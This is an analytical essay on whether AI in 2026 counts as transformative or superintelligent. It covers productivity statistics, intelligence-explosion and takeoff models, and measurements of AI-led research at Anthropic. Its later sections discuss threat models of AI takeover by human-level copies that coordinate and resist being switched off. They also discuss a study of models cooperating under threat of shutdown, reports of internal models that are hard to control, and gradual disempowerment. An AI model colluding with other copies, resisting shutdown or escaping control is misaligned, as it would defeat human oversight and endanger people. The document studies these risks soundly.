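American labour productivity (output per hour worked) rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely, and the increase over the full year was 2.1 per cent, lower than the revised figures of 3.2 per cent for 2024 and 2.3 per cent for 2025 in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Productivity growth therefore slowed while the models improved. The figures are also uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics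 estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4 per cent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and later raised the estimate to 2.1 per cent. An effect as small as the one the OECD expects could take years to show clearly in such data.

American output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. Growth almost 1.5 times as fast would be large enough for the lower category, which Jones calls Economically Meaningful AI, but he was writing about total factor productivity, not output per hour. AI can be responsible for at most part of the increase, because the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT existed.

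Workers' share of output is the only figure that looks unusual. It fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Trammell and Korinek count AI as transformative if it ends the long stability of this share, so someone could argue that their test is close to being met. That argument would need evidence that AI caused the fall, because the share had been drifting down since around 2000.

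The labour market shows no upheaval either. HRD America reported unemployment of 4.0 per cent in November. By contrast, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for 2030. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before.

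### The clauses of transformative AI

| Definition or condition | Verdict for 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's rough definition, read literally | Not met | Growth, employment and productivity are all within their normal range |
| His science condition | Cannot be judged | It depends on a technology that people credit with a transition afterwards |
| His jobs condition, by number of jobs | Not met | Much of the world's work is physical |
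| His jobs condition, by share of wages | Cannot be judged, but probably not met | The answer depends on how much desk work AI can do unaided |
| His condition on surveillance, weapons and other AI-centred technology | Cannot be judged | It too depends on what people conclude afterwards |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | Not met, as far as the figures show | Labour productivity is growing 1.5 times as fast as in the last cycle, not 3 to 5 times |
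| Cotra, 2020 | Probably not met | Heavy users of AI show gains far below what tenfold growth would require |
| Dafoe: AI that "could lead to" radical change | Probably met | It requires only the potential |

AI now meets part of the science condition. OpenAI's model meets Karnofsky's requirement of working "unaided by humans" for individual theorems, but not for a research programme, because OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Developing a new energy source or medicine would also require experiments. Cost is not an obstacle, since a thousand dollars would pay a mathematician for only a short time.

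The condition also requires a technology, and so far there isn't one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he has no doubt that some uses would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. One result improves the theoretical limit for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the world's computing, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

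Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level, narrowly transformative AI, may already apply within mathematics, because a theorem cannot be un-proved and the change is therefore practically irreversible. djbinder points out that this makes mathematicians worse off than professional Go players, who can keep competing with each other however strong machines become. Twenty-eight Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies risk closing lines of inquiry before those lines have produced new techniques or understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. Pure mathematics may not be a large enough domain to qualify, however, since the examples given for the narrow level were warfare and education.

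The economic figures contradict claims that AI has already transformed the world in the wider sense. The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that the Riemann proof "changes everything", while Defector's essay says the recent breakthroughs make no difference to its readers' lives for now. Defector is right about the present, and Aaronson's position seems the most sensible about the future, because mathematics has usually taken a long time to affect anything else. Even after a long time, it might not. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes, but doesn't predict, a future in which AI is robustly superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway.

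### Models that nobody outside can use

Many of the strongest results came from models the public cannot use. OpenAI produced its 372 solutions with an unreleased system, and Alpöge worked with internal versions of Claude. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

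This means the two definitions apply to different systems. The test for superintelligence applies to the best system anywhere, including any that a company has not released. The economic effects that would make AI transformative come almost entirely from models customers can use, apart from what internal models contribute to their makers' own research. Outsiders therefore have to judge superintelligence from published results, and companies are likely to publish mainly their successes. OpenAI, for example, has not said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve.

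The gap also explains some of the missing economic effect, but probably not most of it, because even the public models of 2026 can do far more than most businesses use them for.

### Why the effects are smaller than the abilities

Slow adoption is the most familiar explanation. The Straits Times cites an OECD survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of people used AI for work every day, and most firms that had adopted it had not reorganised their processes around it. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. If this is the whole explanation, today's AI may already be able to transform the economy, and growth would rise even if the models stopped improving.

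The evidence from programming suggests that something else is happening too. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, so slow adoption should matter least there. Yet the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan. A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose that writing code takes up a fraction *s* of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

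1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

which equals 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. On these assumptions, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by no more than 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

AI's missing abilities may be one reason why that other work has not become faster. A model that is right 86 per cent of the time under repeated testing still needs someone to check its work, which takes time. But a company that kept its old, slow approval process would produce the same figures. The study shows that there is a bottleneck, but not whether better AI or better management would remove it.

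The statistics may be missing real benefits. A theorem that a company publishes for free adds only its production cost to GDP, even if it eventually proves far more valuable, and Coyle and Poquiz's work on free digital goods shows that this omission is general. But the explanation fits software poorly. People can download free programs as easily as paid ones, so a large increase in useful free software should have raised downloads even if GDP stayed the same. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that downloads did not rise to match the extra coding.

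*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in computer security. Records of newly discovered flaws have grown quickly, and most of the extra reports for two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, credit AI. The more severe categories have generally accelerated less, and databases of flaws that attackers exploit have grown much more slowly. In mathematics, paper submissions have doubled in some areas in less than a year, but the value of the additional work is hard to quantify. AI seems to increase the total amount of work more than the amount of important work, which counts somewhat against the view that large benefits exist but are hidden.

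Firms could help separate the explanations by keeping the same model for a couple of years. If their gains kept growing as they reorganised, slow adoption was the problem. If the gains stayed flat and then jumped as soon as a better model arrived, before anyone had changed how they worked, the old model lacked some necessary ability. Hidden benefits would show up in quantities, such as patients treated or programs used, and in surveys of how much money people would want for giving up AI for a month.

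## How soon superintelligence would follow transformative AI

If superintelligence arrived a few months after transformative AI, the two terms would describe nearly the same period, and governments would need one plan for both. They could not study how the first system affected wages before writing laws for the second, because writing laws can take longer than a few months. If the gap lasted decades, governments would need a separate plan for each. Workers could retrain, institutions could adjust, and researchers could use the earlier systems to work out how to control the later ones.

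Superintelligence could come before transformative AI if AI counts as transformative only once the world has changed, since AI's abilities in mathematics are already far ahead of its effects on the economy. Forecasters mostly avoid this problem by measuring the time between two levels of ability.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The case for a short gap goes back to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". His argument has three steps:

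1. An ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
2. The machines it designs are more intelligent than it is, and can design better ones still.
3. As this repeats, machine intelligence rises far above ours.

The first step follows from Good's definition, but the second does not follow from the first. A machine slightly better at design than its makers might only manage to build its equal at a lower cost. Even if every generation did improve on the last, the improvements could shrink. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would stay below twice the first, however many generations followed. The argument also includes no timescale, so it is consistent with a series of improvements that takes a century.

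The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries. His best example is computer chips. Their density doubled at a fairly steady pace for decades, but each doubling came to need about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more work than the last, and progress may slow even though the designers keep getting better.

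A simple growth model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much better AI speeds up research, and β measures how much harder research becomes as AI improves. If λ is larger than β by 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time A quadruples, and Good gets his explosion. If β is larger by 0.5, the growth rate halves instead. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate.

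The history of chips is good evidence that β is above zero, but much weaker evidence that β exceeds λ. Chip companies had to find and train their extra researchers, whereas better AI would itself supply more research. Genewein and colleagues describe acceleration and deceleration as "racing against each other" and warn that the difference between the two rates is hard to measure early on.

Another reply to Thorstad is that an explosion does not have to last to produce superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues agree with him that continued acceleration is a strong assumption, and they expect the growth curve to flatten into an S-shape eventually. But superintelligence requires only a finite improvement, so AI could reach it before the curve flattens.

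Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, and this argument is harder to answer. A million digital researchers sharing one set of computers have to wait for one another's experiments to finish. In the model, that would make λ small however clever the researchers were.

### Where takeoff begins

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called it fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

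In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson measures an earlier stretch than Bostrom does, from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He thinks this stretch matters more. One good reason to agree is that AI able to do half of all cognitive work could already disrupt labour markets and speed up AI research before Bostrom's takeoff begins.

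Davidson's model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train a system with the efficiency of its software. His best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. The model simulates how long that increase would take. As AI takes over more research tasks, software improves faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks. The median result was about three years, and Davidson thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year.

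These estimates are now historical. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model originally put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model's median dates for AGI are in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can depend on where the measurement starts. Suppose AI took 15 years to go from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them, then became superintelligent in two months. Davidson, who measures the first period, would call this takeoff slow, while Bostrom, who measures the second, would call it fairly quick. Transformative AI would probably arrive during the first period, since Karnofsky's jobs condition requires AI to do most of the work of 2016, not all of it. The gap between transformative AI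 and superintelligence would then include the end of the first period and all of the second. By Davidson's 2023 estimates, that gap would last roughly four years at most.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, divides the route to superintelligence into smaller steps.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project |
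| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's judgement and automate all research on AI software |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least equal the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Surpass the best people by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

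The last milestone compares the machine with individuals, so it is easier to reach than DeepMind's standard of a whole research field.

In the model, progress from the automated coder to the superhuman researcher depends mainly on "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Fast coding lets a company prepare experiments sooner, but it soon has more of them ready than its computers can run, and extra coding then helps less and less. Better taste still helps, because the company learns more from each experiment. This partly answers Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, since a company with limited computers can still make better use of them.

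The forecasters test whether taste alone could cause an explosion by comparing how long AI takes to double the speed of research with how long the next doubling takes. In the model behind *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves.

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, take 19 months when each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five years when all take the same time, and 13 years when each takes 1.2 times as long. The doublings speed up in 38 per cent of the model's simulations, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The full model gives faster takeoffs than these calculations because it also includes growth in the supply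 of computing power.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 43 per cent chance that it would follow within three. He raised these figures to 30 and 60 per cent, largely because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better hardware. This shortened his median estimate of the gap from more than three years to between one and three. Kokotajlo also adjusted his forecast towards a shorter gap.

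An automated coder does not by itself meet most definitions of transformative AI. An AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks very likely would, at least under definitions that require only the potential to transform the world. Since such an AI would come later than an automated coder, the gap between transformative AI and superintelligence could be considerably shorter than Lifland's figures.

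The forecasters do not claim much certainty. Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on its start date. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about particular settings.

The forecast dates have also moved a long way in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the April 2025 scenario, in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. With median settings, the December 2025 model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in December 2031. Most of that delay came from changes to the model, not from disappointing progress. A 2026 revision lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs because it included the time a company needs to train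 a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. By then, however, the forecasters had new evidence that progress was speeding up.

### How much AI research AI does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regular public figures on the share of AI research done by AI. According to its own first figure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

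Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" means level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work Anthropic measured was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

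The figure is good evidence that the division of labour changed quickly. It does not show that Claude could build its successor without people, or that research went 26 per cent faster. A task might take just as long when Claude leads it, and the tasks that people still lead may determine how fast a project goes. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-produced work is risky.

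People estimating the effect on speed often confuse three quantities: the amount of code a company writes, the amount of research each person gets done, and the rate at which the company's AI improves. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that each researcher's output still more than doubled, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

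AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because experiments still need computers and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI to progress twice as fast. The AI Futures Model seems to imply a factor of about eight. Anthropic estimated that progress would double only if the productivity gain were roughly ten times what it had observed, which would mean a factor of around 40. Depending on which estimate is right, the same productivity gain could speed up AI progress dramatically or only slightly.

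To measure progress more directly, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

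Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR ruled out the simplest rival explanation, extra computing power. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it continued.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the effect comes from work that Claude does not lead. If Claude had instantly done the 26 per cent of the work that it leads, and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is for October, when Claude's share may have been higher, but that share would have had to reach half to double the speed by itself. AI probably accounts for much of the difference by helping people with the rest of their work.

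The published evidence for all this is thin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers can check the benchmark trend but have to trust METR about the causes. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

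### Whether the explosion has begun

The pace of progress in the benchmark data roughly doubled in late 2025, but this is not yet an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument requires the pace to keep rising as AI improves. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the increase. A feedback loop, unlike a one-off improvement, should raise the pace further over the next year. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its current one.

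Anthropic has set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed that threshold already.

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion now seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the update goes slightly too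 far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. But he thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 only a negligible chance.

These updates are mostly about when takeoff starts. They tell us about the length of the gap between transformative AI and superintelligence only if the recent acceleration shows that AI's gains are outpacing the growing difficulty of research, and a single year of data cannot establish that. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate delays.

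Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best empirical case for later dates. Forecasters often measure AI's ability by the length of task it can complete, based on how long a person would need. Benchmarks can include only tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and Naam argues that this favours tidy problems. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to show that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied.

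Naam's evidence and METR's are compatible because METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. It is still unclear how much of AI research consists of such tasks. Making a program run faster has a clear test of success, but deciding which idea to test with a month of computing does not. If work without a clear test limits progress, Naam's data are the better guide to the speed of takeoff.

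### Superintelligence without an explosion

Superintelligence could follow human-level AI fairly soon even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues describe recursive improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence. Developers could also scale up present methods, find a new paradigm, or combine many human-level systems into a collective that can do what no member can do alone. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others.

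They estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly trends. Chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Rounded down, this estimate is a tenfold increase a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Each factor is uncertain, and other published estimates are higher.

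This growth rate gives a rough estimate of the gap without an intelligence explosion. On the low reading used earlier, DeepMind's definition requires a superintelligence to do 200,000 years of expert work in about a year. If a company can run 1,000 expert-level copies at ordinary human speed on the day it first builds them, it needs 200 times as many to do that work in a year. At tenfold yearly growth, it would have enough copies after about 2.3 years. If spending stops growing and only chips and algorithms improve, at a combined rate of about four times a year, it would take just under four years.

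The estimate assumes that the copies divide the work well, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether a group of near-identical systems gains much from working together. But the estimate does not require any copy to become more intelligent, so an argument against explosive self-improvement does not weaken it.

Recursive improvement also includes more than an AI rewriting its own code. A system can generate proofs, tools or examples that later systems learn from. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by training on games it played against itself. Groups of systems can also specialise, use the resources they save to add members, and then specialise further. Both processes could make AI more capable even if AI never became much better at designing AI.

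Genewein and colleagues list several frictions that could lengthen the gap, but they do not know which will slow progress and which might stop it for years.

| Friction | How it could delay superintelligence | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good material for training | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
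| Limits of neural networks | Present methods cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Better hypotheses and fewer wasted experiments |
| Human abstractions | AI trained on our concepts cannot form new ones | Learning through interaction, or large collectives |
| Evaluation | People cannot reliably grade superhuman work | AI that helps with the grading |
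| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or companies limit development | Commercial and international competition |

The difficulty of evaluating AI's work may be the most serious obstacle in the last stage before superintelligence. AI could become superhuman in fields where a computer can check its work, such as mathematics, but remain near human level at strategy, management or moral judgement. That would delay superintelligence under any definition that requires superhuman ability across a broad range of fields.

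Genewein and colleagues also think the arrival of human-level AI is more likely to bring a series of transformations than one great change, as AI produces breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. Transformative AI would then have no single date from which to measure the gap. Some of the changes would take a long time however intelligent the machines became. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* observes that even a self-improving AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. Superintelligence could therefore arrive partway through the series, after AI has transformed software and mathematics but long before it has transformed medicine.

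## The case for planning around transformative AI

If AI transforms the world one field at a time, it could do lasting damage before any system qualifies as a superintelligence. People who prefer to plan around transformative AI want a concept that covers any AI that might permanently change how people live, even if it is no smarter than we are.

### Why some researchers prefer the broader term

Karnofsky included narrower systems because there are many routes to transformation and because the risks differ, and both reasons apply to planning. Someone who prepares only for superintelligence ignores most of the routes. Karnofsky didn't describe the different risks in 2016, but he could have meant risks like surveillance. A system that helps a dictator find every dissident does what its owner wants, so research on misaligned AI would do little to prevent the harm. Laws, export controls and political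 opposition might do more.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that sceptics may be willing to discuss transformative AI. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, they observe that many people think a change as large as the industrial revolution is centuries away for AI, or impossible, but these people may still discuss AI that matters as much as electricity did. This argument depends on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, which counts such AI as transformative. Karnofsky's definition requires a change as large as the industrial revolution, so sceptics would have to discuss the change they doubt, though they would not have to accept that a machine could match the human mind.

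The term's breadth is also its main weakness. A ministry that decides to prepare for transformative AI still doesn't know whether to prepare for drone swarms, automated laboratories or mass unemployment. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone admit that the term's inclusiveness is a limitation as well as a strength, which is partly why they devised their three levels.

The strongest argument for planning around transformative AI is that AI far less capable than a superintelligence might be able to cause a catastrophe.

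### Takeover by AI at the human level

In a 2023 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that the whole case for being extremely worried about AI can be made on the assumption that it will never be smarter than a human. People can argue for a long time about what a vastly superior intellect could do, and some stop listening because they doubt that extra intelligence brings much extra power. Rather than dispute this, Karnofsky asks them to imagine enormous numbers of machines that are as capable as the most capable people and have different values from ours.

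He had worked out how large the numbers might be in 2022, with figures from Cotra's forecast. Suppose that around 2036 a company trains a system that can do more or less anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer. Training takes 10^30 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic, and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run. If the company then spends as much computing on running copies as it spent on training, it gets

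10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

of work. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work, or roughly 300 million copies running for a year each.

Three hundred million copies would be over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, reserves included, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons probably understate how much the copies could do. They don't sleep, so each could work three eight-hour shifts a day, making them equivalent to nearly a billion full-time workers. They could also earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

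Training a system costs far more than running it, so whoever can afford the training can afford to run a great many copies. Even if a company spent its entire budget on training, any delay seems unlikely to last long, because investors would surely pay to run a system that had just been shown to do most office work.

### How the 2022 assumptions have aged

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a similar estimate for a system that actually existed. They put the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 19 trillion tokens a day, and then asked how many tokens a person gets through in a working day. They tried two answers:

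- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such work needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

Their combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

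Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run one copy of a model has held up fairly well. Denain and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI used to serve its customers performed about 10^25 operations a day. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations a second per copy, those chips could run 1.2 million copies around the clock, enough to fill about 3.5 million eight-hour shifts. That is half of Epoch AI's central estimate, which is close given the calculation's wide range.

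His training run looks much further off. At 10^25 operations a day, 10^30 operations would take about 270 years. If the supply of computing power grew 3.75-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues' figures for chips and spending imply, the same part of OpenAI's fleet could complete the run in 100 days by about the end of 2030. A company might also reach the human level with a smaller run, but it would then have fewer copies. The computing used in a run of 10^28 operations would be enough to run only about 3 million copies for a year.

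On the other hand, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that rate applied to GPT-5's work, the money that paid for 7 million digital workers in October 2025 would pay for about 90 million a year later.

The assumption that a single system would reach the human level at everything at once has proved the least accurate. The AI of 2026 is far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them on simple visual puzzles. Denain and colleagues stress that their 7 million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million employees, because GPT-5 could do only some of what an employee does. The number of copies is a poor measure of power unless one also knows which tasks the copies can do and which of those tasks still require people.

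### Whether the copies would share goals

AIs that outnumber people would not necessarily oppose them. In 2022, Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity and asked whether they could succeed. Turning his example into a prediction requires showing that the copies would want the same thing and work together to get it, and that people could not switch them off.

Copies of one model may have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that an AI's objectives come from its training, the instructions of its operator and user, and whatever it has accumulated in memory. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, their instructions give them competing goals.

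Defenders of the example can argue, plausibly, that AIs built by similar methods would still resemble each other more than they resemble us, but this doesn't mean they would share a purpose. A better answer is that the AIs need not agree about everything. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that European empires fought one another throughout their conquest of other continents. Rivalry among AIs would protect people only if at least one powerful side had a reason to protect them.

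### Whether they would cooperate

Some recent evidence suggests that similar AIs cooperate without being told to. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, discuss incidents in which OpenAI models helped one another during training runs, often in ways that lowered an individual copy's chance of completing its task. They warn that loyalty to the group is only one possible explanation. The copies may have had goals that another copy's success would serve just as well, or they may have found it easy to coordinate because each could guess what the others would do.

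These explanations predict different behavior. A copy that cares about its group should keep helping when another copy's reward conflicts with its own, while a copy that helps only because their goals coincide should stop. To separate such motives, Perrault and Wilder put current models in a simulated economy where each model has a balance of credits. In each round, the model chooses among packages of tasks that earn different amounts for itself and for another model. It pays 10 credits in upkeep at the end of the round and is permanently shut down if its balance drops below zero. In one round, for example, the model has 9 credits and the other has 20, so a generous choice could get it shut down.

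Different models cooperated for different reasons. Their behaviour also changed dramatically with the framing of the task and the role the instructions suggested, so Perrault and Wilder don't expect the results to predict much about new settings. This makes it hard to forecast a worldwide alliance of AIs from a few incidents. It is also hard to rule one out, particularly as developers begin to train agents to work independently for long periods alongside other agents.

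### Whether people could switch them off

The AIs in Karnofsky's example have no bodies and run on computers that belong to people. He accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a very large population of AIs could probably find some way to protect itself and then gather enough resources to overpower everybody else. He expects that by then companies and governments would have given AI a part in running much of the economy, including some robots and weapons. He also does not think it would help for many companies and states to own the AIs if the AIs on every side were prepared to act together.

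A takeover would be bad for almost everyone, though, which gives people a common interest that the two sides in a civil war don't have. Karnofsky guesses that people would also get some warning, but he notes that revolutions often give warning too, and that people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

This premise seems weakest just after training, when all the copies run on one company's machines and nobody depends on them yet. A few people could then shut them all down with little disruption. The premise becomes more plausible as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on AI, because turning everything off would itself be a disaster, and governments would hesitate until they were certain. The danger therefore grows with adoption as well as ability, and an effect-based concept is useful for tracking adoption.

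The arithmetic undermines the view that people are safe as long as no machine is smarter than they are, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely, because all three premises are uncertain.

The same numbers could also be to our advantage. Karnofsky suggested in the interview that if human-level AIs were trustworthy enough to help, they might do thousands of years' worth of alignment research in a few months. He called the idea lazy and said there was "a lot to hate" about it, since it relies on systems that may not be trustworthy, but he thought it could work. A plan built around this period would focus on making the first human-level systems safe enough to use as researchers, even if the methods that control them would fail on anything smarter, as some people argue.

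He also said that the case for planning depends most on the assumption that AI will change the world quickly. If the change were slow, he would be tempted to work on other problems and deal with each difficulty as it appeared, because attempts to anticipate unfamiliar futures usually go wrong. He thinks AI is an exception because going from roughly human-level systems to very powerful ones might take only months or years.

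### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well today largely because they need people. If AI takes over the work people do, these systems will no longer need them and may stop serving their interests.

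People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without meaning to, because institutions depend on their labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind of influence because we have never seen a society without it.

About 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies sell coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would also lose business to firms that let AI decide.

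Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. This gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population healthy and educated, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Rulers of countries that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would depend on its citizens even less.

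Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its believers usually dies out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this safeguard would no longer hold if AI systems wrote, selected and spread most ideas, since an idea could then flourish no matter how much it harmed people.

Using one institution to correct another can weaken people in a new way. For example, a government could tax AI profits and give everyone an income. This would address citizens' economic weakness but reduce their political power, because they would depend for their living on a government they once funded. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

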